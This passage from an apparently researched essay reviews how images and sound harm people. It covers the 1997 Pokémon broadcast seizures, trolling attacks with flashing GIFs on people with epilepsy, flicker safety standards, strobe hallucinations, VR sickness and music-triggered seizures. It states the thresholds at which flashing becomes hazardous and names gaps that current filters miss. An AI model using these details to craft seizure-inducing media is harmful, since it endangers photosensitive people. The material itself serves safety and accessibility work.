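Radford's comparison of symptoms has a similar weakness, since it groups the children who convulsed with those who felt sick. His table lists stiffness as absent among the *Pokémon* patients, but his article quotes a 15-year-old girl who felt her body becoming tense and remembered nothing afterwards. It also describes the ten convulsions in Yamaguchi as a type that usually involves stiffening.

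The argument is stronger for the mild cases, because children answered the surveys after hearing the news. Furusho and colleagues (2002) found that 2.6% of viewers had minor symptoms such as headache or nausea during or soon after the programme, and another 2.7% had symptoms that began later. About 80% of patients with seizures had a personal or family history of seizures, compared with 29% and 27% in the two milder groups. The children with mild symptoms were therefore a different group, and most were probably not having small, unnoticed seizures.

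But flicker might directly cause nausea or eye strain in people who are not photosensitive, so symptoms that do not come from a seizure are not necessarily psychogenic. Watanabe, Imada and colleagues found that dim coloured flicker evoked activity in the visual cortex of ordinary volunteers. The activity built up over as much as a second, and its strength depended on the combination of colours. This makes a physical cause plausible, though the researchers measured brain activity, not discomfort. In Furusho's survey, affected children were also more likely to have sat close to the screen, in a dim room, concentrating on the programme. Sitting close and dim lighting both strengthen the effect of flicker, but children who felt ill may also have been more likely to remember sitting close.

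Researchers could have separated these causes by asking whether children who heard the news but missed the episode also had headaches and nausea. Without that comparison, the share of mild cases caused by suggestion is unknown. Radford and Bartholomew are right that few of the 12,000 had seizures, but they have not shown that the news made most of the others ill. It is likely that the flashes caused most of the hospital cases and that the mild ones had a mixture of causes.

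### What share of viewers went to hospital

The number of viewers is less certain than the number of patients. TV Tokyo estimated that 3.45 million children aged 4 to 12 were watching. That figure excludes teenagers, who made up much of the hospital total, so dividing the number of patients by it overstates the risk. Sheets, in *How Pokémon sent hundreds of Japanese children to hospital in 1997*, gives 4.6 million households, but some households had several viewers. A third estimate, 7 million children, best matches the patients' ages, but its basis is unclear.

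The last column of the table shows how many viewers would have photosensitive epilepsy at the usual estimate of 1 in 4,000.

| Audience estimate | Hospital cases per 10,000 | Equivalent to | Viewers expected to have photosensitive epilepsy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.45 million children aged 4 to 12 | 2.0 | 1 in 5,000 | about 860 |
| 4.6 million households, counting one viewer in each | 1.5 | 1 in 6,700 | about 1,150 |
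| 7 million children | 1.0 | 1 in 10,200 | about 1,750 |

On every estimate, fewer people went to hospital than the number expected to have photosensitive epilepsy, so the hospital cases can be explained without an unknown weakness in the general population. The comparison is only rough, because some patients had no seizure and some people with seizures stayed at home. *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026) also states that photosensitivity peaks between the ages of 7 and 19, so a prevalence figure for the whole population may be too low for these viewers.

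The two groups also overlap less than the totals suggest. If the 76% from Aichi holds nationally, about 520 of the 685 had never had a seizure before, and most of them would not have been counted as having epilepsy. The other 165 or so equal less than a tenth of the 1,750 viewers expected to have photosensitive epilepsy, so most of those viewers apparently watched without needing an ambulance. Some were taking medication, and others may have sat far from the screen or been looking away.

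By the estimates Jordan and Vanderheiden cite, between 21,000 and 560,000 of 7 million viewers would have a photoparoxysmal response, which is an abnormal response to flashing light. Even at the lowest figure, only about 3% of these viewers went to hospital.

Takashi Hayashi's team estimated the seizure rate in Yamaguchi at more than 1.5 per 10,000, ten times the British rate of first seizures from video games. The British figure covers a year of play, while the Yamaguchi figure covers a single evening, so the sequence was far more dangerous per minute of viewing than an ordinary game.

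The broadcast sent many people to hospital mainly because its audience was so large. The sequence combined a large flickering area, deep red and a flash rate well inside the dangerous range, yet at most 2 in 10,000 viewers went to hospital. It could still overwhelm emergency services if enough people saw it at once. At the lowest rate in the table, about 10,000 of 100 million viewers would go to hospital.

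The harm was also brief for most of those affected. Accounts record no deaths, though with hundreds of convulsions in one evening, someone could easily have died from a fall or choking. Most of the children were watching at home, where it is relatively safe to lose consciousness.

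## Deliberate attacks with flashing images, and the protections against them

The *Pokémon* broadcast was an accident, but since 2008 people have also used flashing images to hurt others on purpose. The attackers took flicker that doctors already knew was dangerous and sent it to people who were likely to be susceptible.

### The attacks

Over a weekend in March 2008, intruders exploited a flaw in the forum software of the Epilepsy Foundation, an American charity. They posted hundreds of flashing pictures, along with links that looked helpful but led to pages of pulsating colour. According to CBS News' *Hackers Strike Epilepsy Web Site*, some visitors had severe migraines and "near-seizure reactions". Gizmodo's *Hackers Attack Epileptics Forum With Snow Crash-like Seizure Inducing GIFs* reported that a handful of people were affected and that moderators removed the posts after about 12 hours.

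One of the victims, RyAnne Fultz, said she couldn't move or speak while one of the images was on her screen. Her 11-year-old son closed the window after about ten seconds, and she was left with a bad headache, Fox News reported. She may have had a brief seizure, though no diagnosis appears in the news reports. Her case shows why looking away is an unreliable defence, since the image disabled her before she could close it.

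The best-documented attack targeted one person, the American journalist Kurt Eichenwald, who had written publicly about his epilepsy. In December 2016 he opened a Twitter message containing a flashing animation and the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts". According to ABA Journal's *Twitter user charged with aggravated assault for sending strobe image*, he had a seizure that lasted eight minutes, long enough to count as a medical emergency.

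Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup* cites the opinion of Eichenwald's neurologist that the seizure put him at greater risk of having more. Four months later, he wrote that his seizures were still not under control. But he had had epilepsy since 1979, with hundreds of seizures in the first few years, so it is hard to know how much of this the image caused.

In 2019 attackers sent strobing images to the Epilepsy Foundation's followers on Twitter by using the charity's name and hashtags. They did not break into any account, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center. How many people they harmed, if any, seems to be unknown.

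In 2020, a similar campaign hit the Epilepsy Society, a British charity, while Zach Eagling, an eight-year-old boy with epilepsy, was raising money for it. Zach was unharmed, but Scottish Legal News' *England introduces world-first ban on ‘epilepsy-trolling’* states that "a number of people around the world" reported seizures. Nobody seems to have published a count or medically confirmed these reports.

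The attackers targeted people with epilepsy, which made the images much more dangerous than they would have been to the general public. About 3% of people with epilepsy are photosensitive, compared with about 0.025% of the general population (1 in 4,000), so a viewer with epilepsy is about 120 times as likely to be susceptible as a viewer chosen at random. Even so, Eichenwald's is the only well-documented seizure from the four attacks.

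### The courts and the law

Prosecutors charged John Rayne Rivello, a former US Marine, with sending Eichenwald the message. A Texas grand jury accused him of assault with a deadly weapon and identified the weapon as "a Tweet and a Graphic Interchange Format (GIF)", an electronic device and his hands (Roberts, 2017). Federal prosecutors also charged him with cyberstalking but dropped that case in November 2017, according to *Feds Drop Charges Against Ex-Marine in Seizure-Inducing Tweet* (Curriden, 2017).

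In December 2019 Texas indicted Rivello again on lesser assault offences, apparently because he was about to plead guilty. The Outline reported that the plea was not finalised, and the court moved the hearing to the end of January 2020. In *Attacker Causes Epileptic Seizure over the Internet*, the security expert Schneier (2019) expected this to be the first conviction for such an attack, but no verdict seems to have been reported since. Eichenwald's civil lawsuit ended in September 2020, when Rivello agreed to pay $100,000 (Mealey's, 2020), so no jury weighed the medical evidence.

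After the attack on Zach's fundraiser, Britain made it a specific offence to send flashing images electronically with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy, under section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*. The sender must either know or suspect that a particular person with epilepsy might see the images, or be able to foresee that someone with epilepsy would be among the viewers. Showing someone such images on a device in person is also an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

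The Act covers links to flashing images and animations that play only when the viewer presses a button. Harm means a seizure, alarm or distress, and the offence depends on the sender's intent, so it applies even if nobody is hurt. Healthcare professionals acting in that role are exempt, so doctors can test patients. The Act sets no numerical limits for flashing and covers any images that carry a risk of causing a seizure in someone with photosensitive epilepsy.

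The offence took effect in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on 31 January 2024. In the government's announcement, *Cyberflashing, epilepsy-trolling and fake news to put online abusers behind bars*, a minister promised that online abusers would be prosecuted "from today". The Ministry of Justice records prosecutions for this offence separately, according to Parallel Parliament's *Crime*, but by late 2026 no individual charge or conviction seems to have been reported in the news. The law would do little to stop a sender who is anonymous or abroad, and it does not cover accidents.

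### The five safety standards

Technical standards limit flashing regardless of the sender's intent. The first were guidelines that the regulator issued after a British television advertisement for Pot Noodle, an instant snack, accidentally caused seizures in at least three people in 1993.

Jordan and Vanderheiden compare the five main standards now in use. Three cover broadcasting: one from the British regulator Ofcom, one from Japan's broadcasters and one from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) covers images on screens in general, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) covers websites. Their limits are similar:

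| Feature | Potentially hazardous level | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Light and dark states differ by 20 candelas per square metre or more, and the darker is below 160 | Japan uses percentages for ordinary video |
| Red | The image changes to or from a saturated red | Only ISO and W3C define this red numerically |
| Rate | More than three flashes in one second | Japan allows five a second for up to two seconds if the change in brightness is moderate |
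| Area | Flashes cover more than a quarter of the screen | W3C uses a quarter of any part of the screen that spans 10 degrees of the viewer's vision |

The standards assume that white on a typical screen is about 200 candelas per square metre, so the brightness limit is about a tenth of the full range. Under the ISO and W3C rules, a colour counts as saturated red if red makes up at least 80% of the combined red, green and blue signal. Flashes of saturated red can fail the rules even when the brightness hardly changes.

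A sequence counts as hazardous only if it exceeds the limits for rate and area and also the limit for either brightness or red. Small, faint or slow flashes rarely cause seizures, and if exceeding one limit were enough to fail, the rules would forbid much of ordinary television. For example, a cut from a dark room to a bright sky exceeds the limits for brightness and area, but it is a single change. A rapidly blinking warning light exceeds the limits for brightness and rate, but it may fill only a tiny part of the screen.

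The choice of three flashes a second reflects tests on 170 photosensitive patients. Only 3% had an abnormal brain response at that rate, compared with nearly 90% at 16 flashes a second. The proportion fell to 4% at 65 flashes a second.

The Ofcom and ISO standards also restrict striped patterns. They exempt stripes that drift smoothly in one direction, because these synchronise neurons much less than stripes that stay still or move back and forth.

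### How much risk remains

In 2002 Binnie and colleagues estimated how well the British limits protect people. They considered people who would have an abnormal brain response if the most provocative flicker filled a 60-inch television, and calculated that only about 0.1% of them would still be at risk from video that stayed within the limits.

The effect of each limit alone helps explain how the estimate can be so low. If flicker is otherwise as provocative as possible, limiting the change in brightness to 20 candelas per square metre leaves about 7% of the group at risk. Limiting the area to a quarter of the screen leaves about 39%, and limiting the rate to three flashes a second leaves about 3%. Multiplying the three percentages gives 0.08%, close to the published estimate.

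Multiplying the factors is valid only if they are independent, meaning that people who respond to slow flashes are no more likely than other photosensitive people to respond to faint or small ones. This is doubtful, because an unusually excitable visual cortex could make someone more sensitive to all three kinds of flash. In the extreme case, where the same people are the most sensitive on every measure, the share still at risk would be 3%.

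An audience of 7 million would be expected to include roughly 1,750 people with photosensitive epilepsy. Of these, 0.1% would be about two people and 3% would be about 50. The rules would greatly reduce the danger in either case.

Broadcasters sometimes break the rules. Jordan and Vanderheiden reviewed Ofcom's published decisions from 2005 to 2021 and found 30 broadcasts that had exceeded the limits, a little under two a year. Viewers made 80% of the complaints that led to these decisions, so the regulator often relied on them to notice breaches. A 2007 promotional film for the London Olympics drew 30 complaints about photosensitive epilepsy. The total of 30 broadcasts includes only known breaches and doesn't measure how many people had seizures.

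### Automatic checking

Checking one minute of suspect video frame by frame can take a person 30 to 60 minutes. Software automates this by measuring how brightness and colour change between frames, adding up the areas that change together and counting the flashes in each second. The Harding Flash and Pattern Analyser, sold since 2001, checks television and video games. It first corrects for movement, so that a passing train does not count as flicker. PEAT, a free tool from the University of Maryland, uses an earlier version of the Harding software to check web content.

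Social media companies have added some protection. TikTok has screened uploaded videos since 2020 and lets users skip those it flags. *Toward Accessible and Safe Live Streaming Using Distributed Content Filtering with MoQ* (Freeman, 2025) notes that this feature does not seem to cover live streams, which are harder to check because the software has to work as the video arrives. Freeman built a prototype that holds back each short segment until another computer has approved it, which delayed the video by about one second.

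Apple added a setting in 2023 that dims flashing lights on its phones, computers and televisions. Because it works on the viewer's device, it can protect people even when a website hasn't checked its content. But the algorithm doesn't strictly follow any of the five standards, and by 2024 nobody had formally tested it on photosensitive people. Direct medical evidence supports an older Japanese filter, which reduces flicker above 10 cycles a second. It eliminated the abnormal brain response in all 11 patients tested, but such a small sample can't rule out failure in about a quarter of cases.

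Changes in technology have left gaps in the standards and tools:

- **Brighter displays:** On a screen set to 500 candelas per square metre, a change that just reaches the limit of 20 becomes a change of about 50. Many phones can go higher still, but people usually keep their screens below 200.
- **Higher frame rates:** Many tools compare each frame only with the one before. At high frame rates a flash can build up over several frames, so no single step reaches the limit. The standards do not specify how fast a change must be to count as a flash.
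- **Larger images:** People sit closer to computers than to televisions, so a quarter of the screen fills more of their view. Flicker that is otherwise as provocative as possible would affect an estimated 57% of susceptible people at that size, compared with about 16% under W3C's stricter area rule.
- **Games and virtual reality:** The player's movements partly determine what appears, so a developer can't check every sequence in advance.

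Modern screens are also somewhat safer. After the *Pokémon* broadcast, researchers examined the televisions of 13 photosensitive children. The sets of children who had seizures during the episode gave off more very deep red light than the others. Current displays produce much less of this light than cathode-ray sets did.

The company that runs an AI video generator can check a clip for flashing in the same way as any other video file, and so can the website where someone posts it. It is unclear whether the companies routinely do this.

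### Hazards that no rule describes

Flicker is easy to filter because researchers know which features make it dangerous and can measure them, but a filter can miss a dangerous feature that the rules leave out. Britain already had guidelines when the *Pokémon* episode aired in 1997, but regulators added red flashes as a risk factor only after the broadcast. The episode's red and blue fields differed in brightness by about 25 candelas per square metre, so a slightly dimmer version would have passed a check based on today's brightness limit alone.

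The current definition of red may be incomplete too. Haigh and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on coloured flicker and found that the distance between the two colours accounted for 75% of the variation in abnormal responses. Some pairs of colours without red might therefore be riskier than the standards assume.

Machine learning does not automatically solve this problem. Barbu and colleagues trained a neural network to make videos safer, using ordinary clips to which they had added flashing. Such a network learns to remove the kind of hazard in its training examples, and there is no reason to expect it to recognise a different kind.

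If an AI found an image that caused harm through some unknown feature, existing filters would probably let it through. Investigators could write a rule once they knew what the harmful images had in common, but it would come too late to protect the first victims. Until then, the only reliable protection would be to block whole categories of media, as in Langford's *comp.basilisk FAQ*.

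## What images do to healthy viewers

Flashing images cause seizures only in the few people who are photosensitive, but other images affect people with no known susceptibility. Striped patterns make many viewers uncomfortable, strobe lights make nearly everyone hallucinate, and virtual reality headsets often cause nausea. Looking at coloured stripes for a few minutes can change how a person sees colour for months. These effects are relevant to the fear about AI because an image that could harm the general public would have to work on people who aren't known to be susceptible.

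### Visual discomfort

Looking at certain images can cause visual discomfort, which includes eye strain, headache, unease and illusions of movement or colour. These images have the same features that endanger photosensitive people, such as even, high-contrast stripes. Hibbard and colleagues report that most people experience this discomfort to some degree.

Their explanation starts with the statistics of natural scenes. Any image is mathematically a sum of waves of light and dark, from broad waves that span the whole picture to fine ones that make up its texture. In landscapes and forests, waves that are twice as fine have about half the contrast. Researchers call this the 1/*f* pattern because contrast is roughly proportional to 1/*f*, where *f* is the number of waves per degree of vision. It arises because brightness usually varies less within an object, such as a leaf, than between objects.

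The visual cortex seems to be adapted to images of this kind. A typical natural scene strongly activates only a small share of its neurons, which saves energy. A striped blind breaks the 1/f pattern because most of its contrast is at a single scale. The most uncomfortable images have too much contrast at 3 to 9 waves per degree, where vision is generally most sensitive. Many neurons then respond strongly at once and need more oxygen. Hibbard and colleagues suggest that discomfort helps limit this demand, presumably by making people look away.

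An image's departure from the 1/f pattern predicts nearly half the variance in people's discomfort ratings, for photographs, paintings and random noise. That is a correlation of about 0.7, which is high for a measure that doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Most brain measurements also support the explanation. In one study, photographs of building fronts that followed the 1/f pattern closely were more comfortable to look at and evoked a smaller blood-oxygen response in the cortex. But some studies that measured only small regions of the brain found the opposite, and a study of the chemicals that excite and inhibit neurons gave mixed results.

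The meaning of an image also explains some of how people react to it. People with trypophobia feel disgust at clusters of holes, especially on skin, where holes suggest disease. Scrambling the image can disrupt this reaction even when the contrast at every scale stays the same, so contrast alone can't explain it.

Flicker is generally more unpleasant than still patterns. It is worst at about 20 flashes a second, even when the brightness varies by only a few per cent. Flicker too fast to see can also cause headaches. Fluorescent lighting, which flickered 100 times a second, spread in the 1950s, but researchers did not show that it had this effect until more than forty years later. A mild hazard can therefore go unnoticed for decades if its cause is invisible and its symptoms are common.

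Some people look away from a striped pattern at once, while others feel nothing. Young people and those with frequent headaches or migraine feel more discomfort, and the stripes can trigger an attack in people with migraine. People can easily look away from an uncomfortable picture, but they can't easily avoid the lighting or wall panels in the room where they work.

### Computer models that predict discomfort

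In *Uncomfortable images produce non-sparse responses in a model of primary visual cortex* (2015), Hibbard and O'Hare tested the energy explanation on a simulation of the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Images that people find uncomfortable produced larger responses than typical images, and the activity was spread over more of the simulated neurons.

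*A mechanistic account of visual discomfort* (Penacchio, Otazu and colleagues, 2023) used a more realistic model. At each point in the image, the model has units that each respond to edges of a particular angle and fineness. Some units excite their neighbours and others inhibit them, so the activity keeps changing after the image appears. *A Neurodynamic model of Saliency prediction in V1* (Berga and Otazu, 2018) describes the connections in a model of the same design. Units tuned to similar angles excite one another when their edges form a continuous contour, and inhibit one another when the edges lie side by side.

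Penacchio's team ran 248 pictures of buildings and artworks through the model and compared its activity with the discomfort that volunteers reported. The total strength of the activity, how few units carried it, and how evenly it spread across the image were each good predictors of discomfort, and combining them worked better still. When the team weakened the model's inhibitory connections, it predicted more discomfort. This fits the theory that people with migraine have weaker inhibition, but the team could not measure inhibition in the volunteers, so the result describes only the model.

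Berga and Otazu found that the same design also reproduces illusions of brightness and colour and helps predict where people will look in a picture. They did not adjust its settings for each task, so its success with discomfort is less likely to be a coincidence. Such models can estimate how uncomfortable an image is before anyone sees it, and architects can already check their designs with similar software. But the ratings come from ordinary buildings and paintings, so there is little reason to trust the predictions for far more extreme images.

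### Hallucinations from flickering light

In 1819 the physiologist Jan Purkinje described the geometric patterns he saw when he faced a candle and waved his hands in front of his closed eyes. Hewitt, Amaya and colleagues report in *Stroboscopically induced visual hallucinations* (2025) that nearly everyone in laboratory studies has simple hallucinations of this kind under a bright strobe light. The light usually flashes between 5 and 50 times a second onto closed eyelids, which spread it evenly across the visual field.

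Flashing light can make people see checkerboards, tunnels, spirals and lattices, usually in vivid colours and often rotating or rushing towards them. The patterns are most common at about 8 to 12 flashes a second and weaken if the flashes are irregular. Slower flashes tend to produce warm colours, which may be light coming through the eyelids. Faster ones tend to produce blue, green and purple, which probably originate in the brain.

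An ordinary screen can have the same effect. Shenyan, Lisi and colleagues (2024) used a monitor that alternated between red and black ten times a second, and 30 seconds was normally long enough to produce a simple hallucination (*Visual hallucinations induced by Ganzflicker and Ganzfeld differ in frequency, complexity, and content*). *Sensory dynamics of visual hallucinations in the normal population* (Pearson, Chiou and colleagues, 2016) describes hallucinations from a small flickering white ring, around which grey blobs seem to rotate. The effect is less dependable in some patients, as reported in *Flickering Stimuli Do Not Reliably Induce Visual Hallucinations in Parkinson's Disease*.

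Researchers still disagree about how flicker produces these patterns. One theory attributes them to the way neurons in the visual cortex are connected. Each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits more distant ones, so when flicker drives them all together, the activity can settle into regular stripes or spots. The cortex's map of the visual field is distorted, so straight stripes of activity on it would look like tunnels or spirals to the viewer. Computer simulations reproduce some of these shapes, but they don't account for the grids and lattices that people also report.

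Some people also see faces or scenes, or feel that they have left their bodies. These experiences are less common, especially in laboratories, and expectation may cause some of them. In 1959 a doctor and an inventor introduced a strobe called the Brainwave Synchronizer to help relieve pain during surgery. Researchers later found that it reduced pain only when they told people to expect relief. The device also caused seizures in several patients.

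### Safety data from strobe installations

Dreamachine, an art installation that toured the United Kingdom from May to September 2022, used strobe light to induce hallucinations. Groups of about 30 lay back with their eyes closed and listened to music while white light flashed 7 to 15 times a second for 18 minutes. More than 50,000 people have experienced it (Kemp, 2024, *Dreamachine*).

The organisers took precautions against seizures. Dreamachine's *Frequently Asked* says they admitted only adults because undiagnosed photosensitivity is more likely in people under 18. Visitors also completed a health form. In *A seriously good trip*, Smith (2023) recalls questions about blackouts, migraines, psychosis and relatives with photosensitive epilepsy.

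Beauté, Schwartzman and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping of Subjective Accounts into Interpreted Clusters (MOSAIC)*, sorted 700 sentences that visitors wrote after the strobe sessions. About 27% described coloured patterns and 18% described dreamlike or out-of-body experiences. Another 3.4% described disorientation or anxiety, and a further 3.4% described reactions to the intensity of the light. One visitor felt "intensely anxious and a bit suffocated". These percentages are shares of sentences, not people, and they cover only visitors who chose to write something.

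Some visitors attended a version with the same music but no strobe. Out-of-body experiences appeared in 8% of the sentences in their reports, so the music and setting may explain some of the similar reports from strobe sessions. The analysis found no group of sentences about anxiety, but this sample had only 198 sentences, far fewer than the strobe sample.

The organisers do not seem to have published a count of medical problems at Dreamachine. The best available figures are in *Stroboscopic light stimulation safety within and beyond laboratory settings* (Schwartzman, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports survey responses from four laboratories and two companies. Some of the researchers work for strobe companies.

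| Source | Exposure | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| Four laboratories | About 1,070 participants, some perhaps counted twice | 20 interrupted or altered sessions, mostly from anxiety, sore eyes, dizziness or headache; no seizures |
| Phone app | About 3.8 million sessions by a million users | Nine seizures |
| Maker of strobe devices | More than 400,000 sessions | Three seizures, one temporary memory loss and one long trance-like state |

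The companies' figures are not reliable rates, because they include only reported problems. If photosensitive epilepsy affects 1 in 4,000 people, a million unscreened users would include about 250 with the condition, yet the app's owner knows of only nine seizures. The data can't show why the number is so low. The app's screening may have kept most susceptible people away. The light may also have been too weak to trigger many seizures, since a phone torch emits about 50 lumens and strobe studies typically use 1,000 to 5,000. Or many seizures may have gone unreported.

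For people who are not photosensitive, the effects of flicker are short-lived. Hewitt and colleagues report that the hallucinations disappear rapidly when the light goes off. *Neuropsychological and Neurophysiological Mechanisms behind Flickering Light Stimulus Processing* (Mankowska, Grzywinska and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the change that flicker caused in the brain's rhythms lasted about 0.3 seconds after the flicker stopped. A viewer can stop the hallucinations by turning away, covering the eyes or switching off the light.

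### Motion sickness from screens and headsets

Motion sickness affects fewer people than flicker hallucinations do, but it is much more unpleasant, causing nausea, dizziness and sweating. The usual explanation is sensory conflict. When a seated player moves through a virtual world, the image suggests that the body is moving, but the balance organs in the inner ear detect no acceleration. A rival theory is that the sickness comes from difficulty in keeping the body steady.

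Headsets can also create a conflict when the user really does move. The picture has to shift whenever the head turns, and any delay means the eyes see the movement after the inner ear senses it. *Mind the Visual Discomfort* (Chiossi, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) reports that delays of more than 20 milliseconds are especially likely to cause discomfort and sickness. Three-dimensional displays also strain the eyes. To look at a virtual object that appears close, the eyes must turn inwards while their lenses stay focused on a screen that seems further away.

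The share of people who become sick depends heavily on the content. In *The virtual reality head-mounted display Oculus Rift induces motion sickness and is sexist in its effects* (Munafo, Diedrick and Stoffregen, 2017), seated volunteers played one of two games for up to 15 minutes. The first game made 22% of players sick and the second 56%. In the second game, 78% of women became sick, compared with 33% of men. Each experiment had only 36 players, so these percentages are imprecise, but the experiments show that sickness can begin within 15 minutes.

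*Factors Associated With Virtual Reality Sickness in Head-Mounted Displays* (Saredakis, Szpak and colleagues, 2020), a larger review, combined 55 articles covering 3,016 people and found no difference between the sexes. Games caused more severe symptoms than other content. On average, about 16% of participants dropped out, though the rate varied widely between experiments. Dropping out is a useful measure of severity because it shows that a person felt bad enough to stop, but it also means researchers rarely see how ill that person would have become.

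More recently, researchers have looked for ways to detect discomfort before the user complains. Chiossi and colleagues recorded the brain waves of 20 people as they looked at sharp and blurred objects in a headset, with the blur in one eye or both. Several brain responses within roughly the first half-second differed between the sharp and blurred objects. The experiment tested blur rather than simulated movement, so it doesn't show that the same signals would predict nausea.

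Motion sickness usually builds up over minutes, which gives people time to remove the headset, and the symptoms normally pass within hours. A few people have a longer-lasting problem, visual vertigo, in which busy surroundings such as supermarkets cause disabling discomfort. Hibbard and colleagues attribute it to a very subtle mismatch between the balance system and the control of eye movements. Some sufferers can no longer drive, but repeated exposure to busy scenes can improve the symptoms.

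### Stripes that change colour vision for months

The McCollough effect, which the psychologist Celeste McCollough reported in 1965, lasts far longer than any of these symptoms. A person spends several minutes looking back and forth between, for example, green horizontal stripes and red vertical ones. Afterwards, black-and-white horizontal stripes look faintly pink and vertical ones faintly green. The colours swap if the person tilts their head by 90 degrees, because the effect depends on the angle of the stripes on the retina.

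The result is easy to reproduce. In an experiment reported in *Neural Adaptation Effects in Conceptual Processing*, two groups viewed opposite pairings of colour and angle. When both groups then looked at the same black-and-white stripes, they saw opposite tints, and the effect was about equally strong in each group.

*The physiology and psychophysics of the color-form relationship* describes the usual explanation, adaptation. Some neurons respond to a particular combination of colour and angle, such as green and horizontal. Prolonged viewing of green horizontal stripes makes these neurons less responsive, so neurons that prefer the opposite colour have more influence when plain horizontal stripes appear.

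But simple fatigue would not last for months. *Synesthesia and the McCollough Effect* compared the effect with ordinary afterimages, which come from the light-sensitive cells of the eye. After people looked at a green heart for 90 seconds, its afterimage faded in about half a minute.

In 1975 Jones and Holding measured how long the McCollough effect could last. They showed volunteers the coloured stripes for about 15 minutes, then tested separate groups after different delays. The effect was still measurable nearly three months later in people they had not tested in the meantime, but it faded much faster in people they tested repeatedly.

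Decay curves help to explain this persistence. The formula that *Synesthesia and the McCollough Effect* uses for a normal viewer is

strength remaining = 1 − *t*<sup>1/3</sup>/12,

where *t* is the time since viewing and 1 is the initial strength. The loss grows with the cube root of time, so it takes eight times as long to lose the whole effect as to lose half of it. The formula reaches zero eventually, which does not fit the longest times that Jones and Holding found, but repeated testing may have speeded up the decay in the people it describes. The effect also lasted about three times as long in seven people with synaesthesia, a condition in which one kind of perception automatically evokes another.

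The McCollough effect can last for months, but it behaves more like learning than an injury. It fades as the person looks at ordinary black-and-white stripes, and viewing the opposite colour pairing can cancel it. It adds a faint tint to certain stripes and leaves the rest of vision unchanged.

Other changes in perception also last a long time without any sign of damage. In *Visual mode switching learned through repeated adaptation to color*, volunteers who wore red glasses on five days got better at adjusting to them quickly, and about 66% of that improvement remained a month later. In *Sound-contingent visual motion aftereffect*, exposure to paired sounds and movements changed how people saw motion for at least two days, but only in the part of the visual field where they had seen the movement. Still, the McCollough effect shows that looking at simple pictures for a few minutes can leave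 an involuntary aftereffect that lasts for months.

### Reach and severity

The effects that reach the most people are also the mildest:

| Effect | Share affected | Usual severity and duration | Reproducibility | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual discomfort | Most people to some degree | Strain or headache; sometimes migraine | Consistent across types of image, but varies between people | Look away, unless the source is the lighting or the room |
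| Flicker hallucinations | Nearly everyone under bright strobe light | Harmless patterns that end with the light | High | Cover the eyes or turn away |
| Headset sickness | 22% and 56% in two games | Nausea and dizziness, usually for hours at most | Depends on the person and the content | Remove the headset; symptoms build up over minutes |
| McCollough effect | Most people with normal colour vision | Faint tints on stripes, sometimes for months | High | Stop looking; it takes minutes to develop |

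Only headset sickness regularly makes healthy people stop what they are doing, and it requires equipment that fills their view. Seizures are much more serious but far rarer. None of these stimuli affects as many people as flicker hallucinations do and as severely as a seizure does.

This pattern could partly be due to volunteers in experiments being able to stop whenever they like. Outside experiments, millions of people have used headsets and strobe apps for fun, and a common severe reaction would be hard to miss. But these people could stop too, so their experience is weak evidence about what hours of the most unpleasant images would do to someone who could not look away.

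## Harm from sound

Doctors know of no sound that triggers seizures in thousands of susceptible people, as flickering light does. Music can cause seizures in a tiny number of patients, each with their own trigger. Very loud sound can injure anyone, but the injury depends on the power of the equipment and very little on what is in the recording. A harmful recording would be harder to escape than a harmful picture, because people can't close their ears.

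### Seizures set off by music

*Musicogenic seizures in temporal lobe epilepsy* (Bratu, Nica and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that about 1 in 10 million people have musicogenic epilepsy, in which music triggers seizures. By that estimate, photosensitive epilepsy is roughly 2,500 times as common. Some cases of musicogenic epilepsy probably go unrecognised, since a person whose seizure starts well into a song may not connect the two. The first seizure occurs at an average age of 28. The seizures usually begin in a temporal lobe, a region at the side of the brain involved in hearing, memory and emotion.

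The triggers vary greatly between patients. One person may react to a single song, another to a composer, an instrument or a singer with a throaty, metallic voice. Some have seizures when they merely imagine or dream of the music, and others only when they perform the piece themselves. Hanif and Musick also list church bells, telephones and machinery as triggers.

Bratu's team describes two patients in Bucharest. One, aged 30, had seizures when she listened to music she liked, and doctors recorded two of them within 15 seconds of the start of a favourite song. Surgeons removed part of her right temporal lobe, which contained abnormally developed tissue, and she was still free of disabling seizures three years later.

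The other patient, aged 40, reacted to current pop songs from the radio that had no personal meaning for her. One song, which she already suspected of triggering her seizures, brought one on after 40 seconds. She had an autoimmune disease of the brain, which doctors treated with antibodies from donated blood. Afterwards they played her the same kind of music for a long time and could not provoke a seizure. Since the songs had not changed, the danger must have come mainly from the state of her brain.

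Emotion seems to matter in some patients. Hanif and Musick describe a brain-scanning study in which emotionally charged music provoked a seizure, while neutral music activated only the auditory cortex. But in another study, familiarity or emotional content accounted for only about 30% of music-induced seizures, and the pop songs in Bucharest show that a trigger can be emotionally neutral.

Speech can also trigger seizures. Cao, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Podcast-induced reflex seizures*, describe a 56-year-old woman in Dallas whose seizures followed recorded Christian sermons by male pastors. She also had psychogenic attacks, which look like seizures but don't involve epileptic activity, so her own account would have been weak evidence. But in hospital, doctors recorded four epileptic seizures while she listened to sermons, all starting in the right temporal lobe. The doctors suggest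 the emotional content was responsible, but she also reacted to male narrators in general, so the sound of the voice may have mattered too.

Photosensitive seizures start within seconds and depend on a few physical features, such as flash rate and area, which affect most susceptible people in a similar way. Music takes longer to trigger a seizure, sometimes several minutes, according to *The neuroscience of music perception*, a 2025 review. The delay suggests that the seizure often depends on what the brain does with the music, such as recalling a memory or building up a feeling. Almost any sudden noise can quickly set off a rarer kind of seizure, which is more like the response to flashing light.

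These differences make music a poor weapon against the public. A song with a billion listeners would reach about 100 people with musicogenic epilepsy, and most of them would have a different trigger. Studying one patient's responses might show what affects that patient, but would reveal little about anyone else. The delay also gives some patients time to leave or switch the music off. The woman in Bucharest now avoids her triggers by wearing headphones.

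### Controlled experiments with infrasound

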